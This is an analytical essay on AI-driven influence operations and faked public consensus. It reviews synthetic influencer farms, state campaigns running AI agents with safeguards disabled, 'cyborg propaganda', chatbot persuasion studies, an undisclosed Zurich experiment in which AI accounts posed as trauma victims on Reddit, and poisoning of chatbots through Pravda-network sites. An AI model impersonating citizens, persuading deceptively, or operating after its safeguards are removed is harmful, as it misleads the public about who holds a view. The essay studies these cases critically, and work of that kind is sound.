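The essay's remaining example is Doublespeed, an American start-up backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. 404 Media's *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of ‘Synthetic Influencers’ to Manipulate Social Media* quotes its offer to "orchestrate actions on thousands of social accounts". AI generates the accounts and posts, and a person does the last 5% of the work as "touch up". According to a 2025 summary of the article, the service cost between $1,500 and $7,500 a month, and the company said it didn't support political efforts.

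404 Media's *Hack Reveals the a16z-Backed Phone Farm Flooding TikTok With AI Influencers* reports that a hacker was able to take control of more than 1,000 smartphones that the company used to run its service. The hack revealed that the company ran at least hundreds of AI-generated accounts, which promoted products, often without disclosing that the posts were advertisements.

404 Media's *Hacker Compromises a16z-Backed Phone Farm* describes another break-in, in which somebody tried to make the accounts post memes calling Andreessen Horowitz the "antichrist". The attempt shows that the accounts were under common control, since whoever got into the company's system could try to post through all its influencers at once.

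Doublespeed shows that a company can sell ready-made personas to anyone with a modest marketing budget. It fits the second level, since clients and staff decide what to promote. Selling a product is also quite different from faking agreement about a law. The phones complicate the essay's claim that a fake mob costs "pennies" to coordinate. Language models have made text very cheap to produce, but an operator still has to make each account look like it belongs to a real person, which took Doublespeed a lot of hardware.

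### Agents that open their own accounts

The strongest evidence for something like a swarm appeared eight months after the *Science* article. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), published in The New York Times, reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used hundreds of AI agents on social media. The agents ran on Chinese models that anyone can download and modify. US officials said the agents handled every stage, from opening accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok to coordinating their posts. In most cases the operators had turned off the safeguards that normally stop a model from doing this.

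This goes well beyond the bot farm of 2024. Of the five properties in the *Science* definition, the reporting supports coordination, little human oversight and activity on several platforms. It is less clear whether the accounts kept consistent identities for long or adapted to the people they interacted with. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the *NYT* investigation, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, wrote in August 2026 that operators had built AI into systems able to "produce, adapt, and distribute content with minimal human intervention". These campaigns probably belong on the third level, or close to it.

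The Times also called them crude, and the most detailed case supports this. IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group, bought 10,000 social media accounts and put agents running on the Chinese model DeepSeek in control of them. Only about 1,000 worked. The agents posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before an Israeli election, and commented on posts to increase engagement. Maor Sellek, a cofounder, said they weren't very successful.

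Sellek also denied that this was an influence campaign and called it defensive research into how people might misuse AI models. He therefore had a reason to play down its success, just as GoLaxy had a reason to exaggerate. Posting on both sides fits a test, but also an attempt to inflame an argument. It would be an odd way to fake agreement, since readers would see people disagreeing.

Schroeder and Kunst's paper came out in October, a few weeks after this report. Its finding still holds if "at scale" means more than several hundred crude agents and "clear evidence" means more than the word of unnamed officials. But the documented evidence is now much closer to what the warning described than it was in January 2026, when Leyton-Brown called full-scale swarms theoretical.

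AI companies also report simpler uses of their models. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, cites a September threat report in which Anthropic said Iranian state propagandists had used its language model, Claude, to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. A former editor-in-chief of the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova had also used Claude to churn out articles, according to the report. Both are level-one uses, in which people do the work with AI's help. DiResta, who studies influence operations, accepts that AI can make foreign campaigns bigger and better, but considers it an open question whether those campaigns influence public opinion.

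### Real people with machine-written opinions

Schroeder and Kunst expect operations that combine people with AI to become common before fully autonomous swarms do. People contribute things that are still hard to fake with software, such as an established account, a reputation among friends and a sense of what will sound right locally. AI adds speed, translation and many variations on a message.

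Language is one reason for this expectation. The October paper notes that language models perform worse in many African languages than in English, so a persona might make mistakes that a native speaker would notice at once. An operator can avoid this by hiring a local person to correct the drafts. Poor performance also gives speakers of these languages little protection, because moderation software has the same weakness and may miss a coordinated campaign.

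Kunst and colleagues use the term "cyborg propaganda" for one version of the hybrid. They imagine a party's app notifying 5,000 supporters that the argument over a tax bill is going badly and telling them to post now. Each supporter opens the app, finds a caption that AI has written to suit their background and tone, and posts it to their own account with two taps. Within minutes the subject is trending, and observers think thousands of people have spontaneously become angry about tax.

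An organiser behind the app chooses the message, sometimes with an AI system suggesting which issues to push. A language model turns that one message into thousands of different posts, using the app's data on how each supporter writes. Software tracks how people respond, and the organiser uses the results to adjust the next message.

Kunst and colleagues distinguish it from older methods by asking whose identity appears on a post and who wrote the words.

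| | People write the posts | Software writes the posts |
|---|---|---|
| **Invented identity** | Troll farm | Botnet |
| **Real identity** | Grassroots campaign | Cyborg propaganda |

Parts of this system are already on sale. Act.IL, an app that organised volunteers to spread political messages, operated until 2022. Greenfly sells software to "synchronize an army of advocates to amplify your message". LogiVote generates a unique comment for each user to post. Kunst and colleagues cite investigative reporting that confirmed it had clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. They treat the companies' marketing as evidence of what the products are meant to do, not of how clients have used them.

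*Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026), an article for the news site Semafor, describes a related business in which "ghost creators" were paid to perform AI-written scripts in nearly identical videos attacking Democrats. The videos reached millions of viewers. The performers were real people, but because they were paid, viewers had less reason to assume they believed what they said than if they had been volunteers.

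Cyborg propaganda is only partly synthetic consensus. If 5,000 people choose to post against a tax bill, 5,000 people really are willing to oppose it in public, and no single operator controls their accounts. A petition with 5,000 signatures would show much the same thing, and nobody would call it fake. But readers of a petition know that the signatories are endorsing one text. When an app disguises one text as 5,000 personal reflections, readers may be right about how many people oppose the bill but overestimate how many reached that view independently.

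Kunst and colleagues take the case for an app like this seriously. Wealthy people and organisations already have ways of making themselves heard, and the app could work as a kind of union for people who don't. The objection is that supporters may become mouthpieces for an organiser they never see. Much depends on whether they read what they post. Supporters who edit a caption to match their own views are still taking part in the argument, while those who tap twice to earn points in the app are mostly letting the organiser use their names.

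### The midterm elections of 2026

Before the US midterms on 3 November, Russian operators faked popularity more directly than the 2024 bot farm had. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg investigation into AI-made clips on X in which Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher appeared to attack Democrats. Some clips urged viewers to join a campaign called #AllDemocratsAreCriminals. Bots inflated the view counts. *How Russia uses AI to meddle in midterm elections* (Gordon, 2026) reports that investigators attributed the accounts to Matryoshka, a Russian operation.

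AI supplied the celebrities here, but faking the audience didn't require it. Botnets could inflate view counts long before language models existed, because doing so takes no persona, memory or conversation. Views are also a weak sign of agreement, since people watch plenty of things they dislike. They are more useful for making readers and journalists think a story is too big to ignore, and for getting ranking systems to promote it.

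Gordon, who writes for a Kyiv newsletter, goes further and says that most pro-Kremlin bots are now AI chatbots programmed with Russian talking points. If that is true, human staff have already lost much of their role, but the view-count case doesn't establish Gordon's claim. A different video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's false claims, which gave those claims an audience without a fake crowd.

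A week after the vote, Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* described a campaign that looks more like synthetic consensus. Hundreds of fake accounts published thousands of posts promoting the chipmaker Nvidia, defending its chief executive and attacking limits on chip exports. Model Republic traced the network to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have gone out of business. Many people have no settled view on export rules, and a lawmaker might easily mistake a few hundred angry accounts for public opinion. We can't tell from the number of accounts whether AI agents ran them or whether any lawmaker noticed.

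In December 2026 it was too early to know how much any of this had affected voters. Eady and colleagues could study the 2016 operation because somebody had surveyed the same people before and after the campaign and had collected their feeds at the time. Their results appeared more than six years after the election. Counts of accounts, posts and views come out much sooner, which helps explain why they dominate discussion of influence operations. These counts measure an operator's effort rather than its effect on voters, and view counts that have been inflated don't measure the audience either.

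### Why silence proves little

Investigators find the operations that make mistakes, such as the Russian bot farm, whose accounts shared an email domain. Accounts with nothing visible in common are harder to catch. The known cases therefore probably make AI-run campaigns look clumsier than they are, and they can't show how many better-run campaigns exist, if any.

Finding no swarms is less reassuring when detectors are likely to miss them, and they will miss more as the fake personas improve. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a swarm is active on a platform. If monitoring would catch an active swarm 90% of the time but finds nothing, she should lower her estimate to about 9%. If it would catch one only 30% of the time, she should lower her estimate only to about 41%.

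Monitoring appears to be patchy. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who said before the midterms that cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners had weakened. The NATO StratCom COE, a research centre that tests how easily customers can buy fake activity on social media, found that platforms differ widely in what they disclose. TikTok published detailed information on covert operations, Meta reported removals for Facebook but not in the same way for Instagram, and X released no enforcement updates during the test period.

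None of this is evidence that hidden swarms exist. An analyst who began by putting the chance at 50% should lower it after a search that finds nothing, even if the search was weak. Someone who treats every failure to find a swarm as proof that it hides well no longer lets evidence count against the idea.

Outsiders can also discover an operation without software that recognises fake accounts by their behaviour. A leak exposed GoLaxy's plans, and a hacker exposed Doublespeed's phones. A large operation needs suppliers, customers and staff, and any of them can talk or leave a server unprotected. An operation run mostly by AI agents would need fewer people, so fewer could give it away.

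## Did online opinion reflect the public before AI swarms?

A swarm can spoil people's picture of public opinion only if that picture was informative before. A sceptic might say that social media never provided a good one. Most people don't post about politics and those who do aren't typical, so trending topics have always reflected what a small group cares about. On this view, swarms make an already unreliable source less reliable, and anyone who wants to know what the public thinks can look at a poll.

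This is the most damaging objection to the essay by Marcus and colleagues, because the essay assumes that democracies have independent voices and could lose them. Much of the research on who posts about politics supports the objection.

### Who writes the political posts

Pew Research Center's *National Politics on Twitter* (2019) covers 1.1 million tweets that 2,427 American adults posted in the year around the 2018 midterm elections. It found that 10% of users wrote 97% of the tweets that mentioned national politics. According to Pew's *A small group of prolific users*, 6% of users wrote 73% of those tweets, and the median user wrote none. Since 22% of American adults used Twitter, about 1% of adults produced nearly three-quarters of ordinary citizens' public tweets about national politics.

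Pew had also surveyed these users, so it could compare their opinions with the country's. The last row of the table is the remainder after subtracting the other two.

| View of President Trump | US public | Twitter users | Tweets about national politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disapproved | 48% | 55% | 72% |
| Strongly approved | 29% | 15% | 25% |
| Everyone else | 23% | 30% | 3% |

Strong opponents of Trump were only slightly more common on Twitter than in the country, but they tweeted about politics more than most users. His strong supporters were scarce on the site but made up some of the gap by posting a lot. People without a strong opinion of him were almost absent from the political discussion there.

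Older users wrote most political tweets even when Twitter leaned left, despite the common description of political Twitter as young and left-wing. Users aged 50 and over wrote 73% of them, and those under 30 wrote 4%. The left-wing label is now out of date. Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, used large national surveys to estimate the balance of political posting. In 2020, Democratic voters' share of posts on Twitter was about 45 percentage points larger than Republican voters' share. By 2024, when the site was called X, Republicans had a modest lead, a swing of roughly 50 points. The margin in the national popular vote moved by about six points between those elections, so the shift on the site was far larger than the shift among voters.

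Some of that swing came from people changing platforms. *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the share of news links on Twitter that went to centre-left outlets fell from 48% to 34% between the two elections. On the newer platform Bluesky, most links go to left and centre-left outlets, while Truth Social users favour outlets on the right, especially the extreme right. Readers now get a different impression of public opinion depending on which platform they use.

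The sceptic is therefore right that online opinion was badly unrepresentative, but calling it "never a signal" goes too far. A reader of Twitter in 2018 would have correctly concluded that more Americans strongly disapproved of Trump than strongly approved, but would have overestimated the gap, which was 47 points among political tweets and 19 points among the public.

### Counting posts as people

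Jay Van Bavel, a psychologist at New York University and a coauthor of the *Science* article, is one of the leading researchers on this distortion. In a 2024 paper, whose abstract appears in beSpacific's *Small fraction of hyperactive social media users*, he, Claire Robertson and Kareena del Rosario compared social media to a funhouse mirror. They argue that norms on social media are often more extreme than norms offline, and that people who take the online norms as typical form false beliefs about what others think, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. In a 2026 conference abstract, *Inside the Funhouse Mirror*, Van Bavel adds that political expression online is far more extreme than what most people privately believe.

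At least one of the warning's authors had already published the sceptic's main premise. Schroeder and colleagues also accept it in the *Science* article, where they say that public debate was far from ideal before swarms, because new technology and weakening democracies had been damaging it for decades. The essay has no such sentence, so it is easier to criticise.

Online opinion can misrepresent the public and still influence the people who read it. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) asked people what share of active Reddit accounts had posted at least one severely toxic comment over 18 months. The average guess across three studies was 41%, but the true figure was 3%. Participants in one study were much more accurate about volume, estimating that those accounts produced 38% of Reddit's content, close to the actual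 33%. Lee and colleagues suggest that people notice roughly how much toxic material there is but attribute it to far too many users.

The size of the error depends on how strictly one defines "toxic". The 3% figure is based only on comments that nine in ten people would find severely toxic. If the threshold is half of people instead, 33% of accounts qualify and people overestimate by only eight points. Confusion about the definition doesn't seem to explain the result, because participants in the second study were good at identifying which comments met it. But people tend to overestimate the size of any small group, so social media may not be the only cause of the error.

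In the third study, some participants learned the true figures. They felt better, saw less moral decline in the United States, and were more likely to realise that other Americans also wanted less harmful content online. Wrong estimates can therefore change what people think of their society. Participants' general cynicism and trust in human nature, however, didn't change detectably.

This supports the part of the argument about swarms that says readers count posts as people without checking. But if a few noisy accounts can already pass for a large part of the public, an operator may not need thousands of personas, and the most novel part of the technology matters less. An operator still has an advantage over real hyperactive users, who push the views they already hold and often push against one another. The operator can pick any view, including one that hardly anybody holds, and have every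 account support it.

Readers also misjudge how strongly others feel. Brady, a psychologist, asked Twitter users how outraged they had been when they wrote particular posts, and compared their answers with readers' impressions of those posts. Readers saw more outrage than the writers reported. In follow-up experiments, these misjudgements led people to think that whole groups were angrier and more extreme than they were.

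People can mistake a majority view for a minority one even without bots. Geiger describes a 2013 Australian study in which people thought only a minority of Australians believed climate change was natural, and only a minority believed humans caused it. In fact, each was a majority view or close to it. Australians also vastly overestimated how many people denied that the climate was changing at all, and sceptics overestimated the most. A swarm promoting denial there would have added to an error people already made.

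### Keeping quiet

In the 1970s the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann argued that people who think they are outnumbered tend to keep quiet. Their silence makes their side look even smaller, so more of them fall silent. She called this the spiral of silence.

If she was right, a fake majority could distort a forum even after the fake accounts are gone. Take the town where 60 residents favour plan B for the pipes and 40 favour plan A. An operator adds 50 personas for A, and 20 of plan B's supporters stay silent to avoid an argument. The moderators then find and delete every persona. The forum now shows 40 real residents on each side, although nobody has changed their mind and plan B still has 60 supporters in the town.

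The evidence that people go quiet online when they feel outnumbered is suggestive at best. Törnberg found that Democrats kept visiting X in 2024 but posted much less, as one would expect if they felt outnumbered. But by then the site had changed its owner, rules and ranking system, and some Democrats may have disliked it. People also stay silent for other reasons. According to the Max Planck Society's *Online discussions*, a field experiment on Reddit led researchers to recommend consistent rules against toxicity and rewards for first-time contributors, neither of which has much to do with being in a minority. The pipes example remains a guess about what a swarm could do. The experiment proposed earlier could test it by asking people for both their public and private opinions.

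### Who mistakes the posts for the public

Social media can influence even citizens who ignore it if the people who inform or govern them take it seriously, as journalists have. *Watching the Democratic debate tonight* (McGregor, 2019) examines 385 news stories about the 2016 US election that used social media posts or statistics to represent public opinion. McGregor also interviewed 18 of the journalists. Several found tweets through their own timelines, and many started with a theory and looked for posts to illustrate it. James Hohmann of *The Washington Post* told her that after a primary debate he could declare Bernie Sanders the winner because of Sanders's online mentions.

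Journalists had polls, but McGregor says that good polling was scarce, trust in polls was falling, and social media offered free, immediate numbers. The sceptic's advice to look at a poll is sound, but professionals in a hurry didn't always follow it. Campaign staff behaved similarly. In McGregor's *Taking the Temperature of the Room*, 13 professionals from the 2016 presidential campaigns explained how they used social media to understand the public.

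News outlets published tweets from fake citizens before AI swarms. In a 2018 Columbia Journalism Review article, Josephine Lukito and Chris Wells reported searching 33 major American outlets for tweets from the Internet Research Agency's 100 most-retweeted accounts. They found the tweets in 116 articles across 32 of the outlets. Nearly 70% of the time, the tweet supplied an opinion about current events. Only 6% of the articles contained one with a false factual claim. *The Wolves in Sheep's Clothing*, a later journal article by Lukito, Suk and colleagues, reports that outlets presented most of the embedded tweets as the voice of ordinary people, alongside other tweets that together represented public sentiment.

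This is some of the best support for the claim that fake voices can mislead without spreading falsehoods. A fact-checker would have passed most of those articles, because the only untrue thing in them was that the quoted American was a real person. It also shows that Russian posts could reach people through newspapers, which Eady and colleagues didn't measure because they counted only posts in people's Twitter feeds. But Lukito and Wells stress that such articles were not common, and some of the outlets published thousands of stories in the same period.

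Politicians say social media is less useful for learning what the public wants than direct contact with citizens or traditional news media. Walgrave and Soontjens (2023), in *How politicians learn about public opinion*, had 775 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland rank eight sources by usefulness, with the top rank scored as 8. Direct contact with citizens averaged 6.34, traditional news media 5.71 and messages on social media 3.90.

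Politicians rated polls slightly below social media, giving 3.76 to polls by outside organisations and 3.70 to their own party's, which weakens the case against the warning. Walgrave and Soontjens suggest that no poll exists for many issues. Social media can also reach politicians through the news media, which they ranked highly, at least where reporters treat tweets as public opinion. The survey dates from 2018 and relies on politicians' own accounts, so it may understate how much a hundred angry replies affect them. Their preferred sources don't seem to inform them well either. In *Inaccurate politicians* (2023), Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues asked 866 politicians in four countries to estimate public support for various policies and found their estimates inaccurate.

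A British case shows how a view might spread from a few accounts to a political party. *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026), from the University of Bath, traces talk of mass deportations on X to a handful of fringe far-right accounts in November 2024. Right-wing politicians such as Rupert Lowe took it up, followed by politicians from Reform UK. The paper cautions against inferring cause from social media data alone. The politicians may have already held these views, or may have responded to the same events as the fringe accounts.

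Only about 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* argues that low internet access could concentrate the harm from swarms, even if internet users don't represent the wider public, because the connected minority includes many of the journalists, officials, teachers and religious leaders who shape debate for everyone else. Radio could carry news of a fake majority to a village without any of the online clues that might have exposed it. The paper presents this as a risk, not an observed effect, and notes that offline institutions and personal trust limit how far such a message spreads.

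### Organised people and invented people

Parties hand out talking points, charities write template letters and unions tell their members when to march. Governments and newspapers can also agree on something false without bots, as many did about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion. A sceptic can therefore argue that institutions have always manufactured agreement and that swarms let outsiders do it cheaply. On this view, people who object to swarms may just have preferred it when only institutions had the money to do this.

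This is partly right, but it conflates coordination, which affects what people say and when they say it, with impersonation, which affects how many people there appear to be. Both have become easier. If a union brings 10,000 members to a march, its organisers may have chosen the date, the route and the wording on every placard, but 10,000 people still chose to give up a Saturday. The size of the crowd is evidence that the organisers persuaded people, whereas an operator can run 10,000 personas without persuading anyone.

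Easier coordination helps outsiders who have supporters but hold no office, while cheap fake personas help anyone with money, including institutions, and are most useful to buyers who have no supporters.

Real people can also answer for what they say. A reporter can ask a marcher why she came, and her neighbours may hold her marching against her. Members of a movement can argue with its leaders or leave. AI personas answer questions, argue or leave only if their operator wants them to, so the operator never has to compromise with them.

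Online accounts fake public agreement when they make readers overcount the people behind them. A dissident who posts under one pseudonym doesn't do this, because readers count her once. If she runs thirty accounts that applaud one another, they will count her thirty times. Using AI isn't necessarily deceptive either. Schroeder and colleagues think that AI tools used with clear disclosure and without impersonation might help people take part in politics if they lack time or struggle with the language. Cyborg propaganda is harder to classify because real people post it, but the posts aren't their independent reflections.

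Online influence can be harmful even without impersonation. The University of Bath researchers cite a *Financial Times* analysis linking Rupert Lowe's popularity on X to endorsements from Elon Musk, the site's owner. Lowe had about a third as many followers as Nigel Farage, Reform UK's leader, but eight of his posts that Musk reshared got more than 10 million views. Musk and Lowe are both real people, and Musk shared the posts openly. His resharing may still have distorted people's sense of Lowe's support more than a small swarm would. Musk's reach is a problem of unequal power, which is different from the problem of fake citizens, and people can object to both.

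### When the bots back a popular view

In August 2025 the American restaurant chain Cracker Barrel replaced its logo, which showed an old man leaning on a barrel, with plain lettering. The change drew a backlash on social media, and the share price fell. In a post, President Trump urged the company to respond to its customers' reaction, which he called "the ultimate poll", according to Bloomberg's *Trump Says Cracker Barrel Should Restore Old Logo After Backlash* (2025). The shares then rose as much as 6.3%. The company soon restored the old logo. "We said we would listen, and we have," it told its guests, according to Bloomberg's *Cracker Barrel Scraps New Logo After Social Media Backlash* (2025).

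Gizmodo's *Cracker Barrel Outrage Was Almost Certainly Driven by Bots, Researchers Say* reports an analysis by the firm PeakMetrics, which attributed about a quarter of the posts about the controversy to bots. People posted the earliest complaints, and botnets then amplified them. PeakMetrics didn't trace the bots to any one organisation, so this may not have been synthetic consensus in the full sense.

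The bots that joined the backlash against the new logo were promoting a view most Americans shared. When YouGov polled 1,002 adults that weekend, 76% preferred the old logo.

In YouGov's poll, only 38% viewed the rebrand negatively and another 38% were neutral, so many of those who preferred the old logo can't have been very upset about the change. The posts seem to have accurately reflected which logo people liked, but not how much they cared. YouGov also ran the poll after days of publicity, so its results can't show what people would have said if they had never heard about the controversy.

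Exposing fake support removes a reason to believe that a view is popular, but it doesn't show that the view is unpopular. If the operator in the town had backed plan B, deleting all 50 personas would still leave B ahead by 60 to 40. Fake support may be weak evidence that a cause lacks real support, but popular causes also have wealthy backers who are impatient for results. Nor is exposure a good reason to ignore the arguments that the personas posted, since an engineer's correct estimate of what the pipes will cost stays correct after a moderator deletes the persona that posted it.

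### What a swarm can still damage

A swarm pushes in a direction somebody has chosen, whereas the sceptic's word "noise" suggests random errors. Ordinary online opinion is skewed too, but a reader who knows how it is skewed can sometimes correct for it. Suppose everyone who favours plan A posts twice and everyone who favours plan B posts once, so the forum shows 80 posts for A and 60 for B. A councillor who knows this can halve A's total and recover the true split of 40 to 60. She can't correct for a swarm without knowing its size and which plan it supports.

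This reply works better for a town forum than for X, where the political lean shifted too much in four years for any rule of thumb to keep up. It suggests that the danger is greatest in the places the essay discusses least. On large national platforms, political posts were already a poor guide to public opinion, and a poll can expose a fake majority on a well-known issue. In a small community where many members post and know one another's habits, online opinion may be a useful guide to what people think, and nobody is going to commission a poll on a local issue like the pipes.

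The thesis is defensible as the narrower claim that one operator can pass off invented people as citizens and mislead those who count them, but not as the claim that AI destroys a reliable picture of what the public thinks. Polls limit that harm but don't remove it, because a poll taken after a swarm has changed people's minds will accurately measure their changed opinions.

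## Is faked agreement the main danger, or one of several?

Faking public agreement is only one of the ways AI might change what the public thinks. A single chatbot can argue someone out of a view, AI tools can repeat falsehoods to people who ask them questions, and news of fake accounts can make people doubt real ones. Some of these dangers don't involve faked agreement, and some don't require a swarm either. Schroeder and colleagues warn of most of them alongside synthetic consensus.

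### One persuasive voice

In December 2025 *Nature* and *Science* each published a large study of whether chatbots can change people's political views. David Rand was a senior author of both studies, and Christopher Summerfield was a senior author of the one in *Science*. Rand and Summerfield also coauthored the warning about swarms.

For the *Nature* study, Rand and his colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, according to Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025). The participants knew that an AI would try to persuade them. They placed themselves between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, chatted for about six minutes with a bot that supported one of the candidates, and then placed themselves on the scale again.

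Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that Harris voters who talked to a pro-Trump bot moved almost four points towards him, while Trump voters who talked to a pro-Harris bot moved about 2.3 points towards her. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that political advertising typically shifts vote choices by less than one point, and that roughly a third of the chatbots' effect remained a month later. But the bots mostly made people feel a little warmer towards the other candidate, and seldom changed how they planned to vote.

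The effects were larger where opinions were less fixed. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, a bot that argued for the candidate people liked less moved them about 10 points. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, the biggest shift came among about 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot proposal to legalise psychedelics.

In a much bigger study in *Science*, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 political issues. An average conversation lasted nine minutes and moved people 9.4 points out of 100 towards the AI's position. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained around 40%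 of the change.

The models were most persuasive when they gave people a lot of information. Telling the models to focus on facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI using the most persuasive combination of methods would move people 15.9 points, but nearly 30% of its factual claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average conversation.

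Adapting the arguments to each person added less than half a point. This weakens another warning in the swarm article, that agents will tailor misleading information to each community's language, culture and emotions. Tailoring might still help a persona pass as a local, even if it doesn't make the persona's arguments any better.

Newer models have been more persuasive than experts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had paid time to research them, but AI still moved people's views 4.6 points further. In a later round, the researchers limited an AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed. It made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and tied with debaters who had since been coached.

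When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had also fallen, from 12.9 points to 1.9. A campaign that wanted lasting change would probably have to keep talking to people.

None of these effects depends on a fake majority, since each person talked to one AI. In real life, the main obstacle to this kind of persuasion is holding people's attention. The participants in the 2026 experiments had signed up for paid research and typically talked for 14 minutes. Few voters would choose to spend that long arguing with a campaign's chatbot.

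A swarm could help an operator get around this, because people already argue with strangers on forums without being paid. In the town that has to repair its pipes, each resident might get to know a patient online persona who argues for plan A in private messages. Nobody would see a majority, so the swarm would not be faking consensus. To avoid suspicion, the personas would have to write short messages at a human pace, and they would lose AI's advantage over skilled people. But an operator could run thousands of them, and few campaigns can hire that many champion debaters.

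### The undisclosed test on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to try to persuade people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community of nearly four million users. People there post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, and they award a "delta" to replies they find convincing.

The team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes a system in which language models wrote 16 possible replies to each post and another model picked the best. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content. For some posts, a model first guessed the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier writing. These personalised replies received a delta 18% of the time and generic ones 17%, compared with 3% for human comments. Replies from a model trained on the forum's own successful comments received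 one 9% of the time.

Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part, and its rules banned undisclosed AI comments. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* adds that the researchers falsely told the models that users had given informed consent. The moderators complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning but considered the risks minimal and the findings important. The team decided not to publish.

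The comparison with human commenters was also weak. The researchers randomly assigned posts among the types of AI reply, but not between AI and human replies. They compared the best of 16 AI attempts with ordinary top-level comments, many of which people may have written hastily. The AI also skipped posts that required recent knowledge.

The AI commented on 1,061 posts, but the draft's results cover only the 478 that remained on the forum. If people were more likely to delete a post after an unconvincing reply, the reported success rate would be too high. The Decoder gives totals of 137 deltas and 1,783 comments, or about 8%. That figure may count follow-up replies and comments on deleted posts, so it isn't a correction to the 17% or 18%, but it shows how much the rate depends on which comments are counted. The researchers also couldn't tell whether anyone who awarded a delta still held the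 new view a week later.

*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, which 33 accounts had posted across 1,515 threads. The accounts therefore rarely appeared in the same thread, and readers saw no fake majority. About 43% of the comments claimed an invented identity and 75% appealed to outside sources, but only 15.5% appealed to what society or some group believes or expects.

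The experiment is better evidence for the danger of a fake witness, which lies between a persuasive chatbot and a fake crowd. A reader may give extra weight to an argument about trauma because a counsellor seems to be making it, even if no other account agrees.

### False claims in AI answers

People also form opinions by asking chatbots. A chatbot can pick up a falsehood from its training data (the text it learns from before anyone uses it) or from web pages it searches to answer a question. Flooding the web with material to try to influence chatbots' answers is called LLM grooming.

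The main suspect is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. A French government agency exposed more than 190 of the sites in February 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), and the network published over 3.6 million articles that year. Schroeder and colleagues note that the sites copy articles across hundreds of domains, are awkward to use and attract few human readers. They infer that the sites are meant for the software that collects text for AI. The developers of TildeOpen, a language model, filtered the network out of their training data because of this threat.

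The sites' design is evidence of what their owners want, but it doesn't show that they have succeeded. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, say that NewsGuard didn't publish all its questions, used obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and failed to separate answers that repeated a falsehood from answers that flagged it as disinformation.

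In their own test, Alyukov and colleagues asked four chatbots 13 questions from locations in Manchester and Bern, and repeated each one, collecting 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported the false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Most of those citations came with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed, although a third of them treated the Pravda network as one side in "conflicting reports".

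Nearly all the citations answered very specific questions that matched Pravda stories and had little mainstream coverage, such as questions about biological laboratories in Armenia. The researchers call this lack of coverage a data void. They conclude that the chatbots lacked reliable sources and that there was little evidence of grooming.

But grooming a chatbot would also work best on subjects that nobody else had written about, so one would expect it to succeed on obscure questions and fail on familiar ones. Grooming explains why some of the false material was online, and chatbots repeat it when a data void leaves them little else to draw on. Riddle, which covers Russia, also argues that the two sets of findings are compatible, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that somebody may create a data void on purpose.

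The test was also small, with all the questions asked in English on one day in April 2025. The chatbots could search the web, so their answers are little evidence of what they had absorbed in training. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, show that public comment sections could carry planted text into training data, so a swarm of commenters could influence AI as well as people.

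### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted the fake video accusing James Talarico, the Senate nominee, of misconduct. The speaker claimed to be Zyon Lewis, a former student of Talarico's. The next day, Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student* (2026) reported that the real Lewis had said he wasn't the man in the video.

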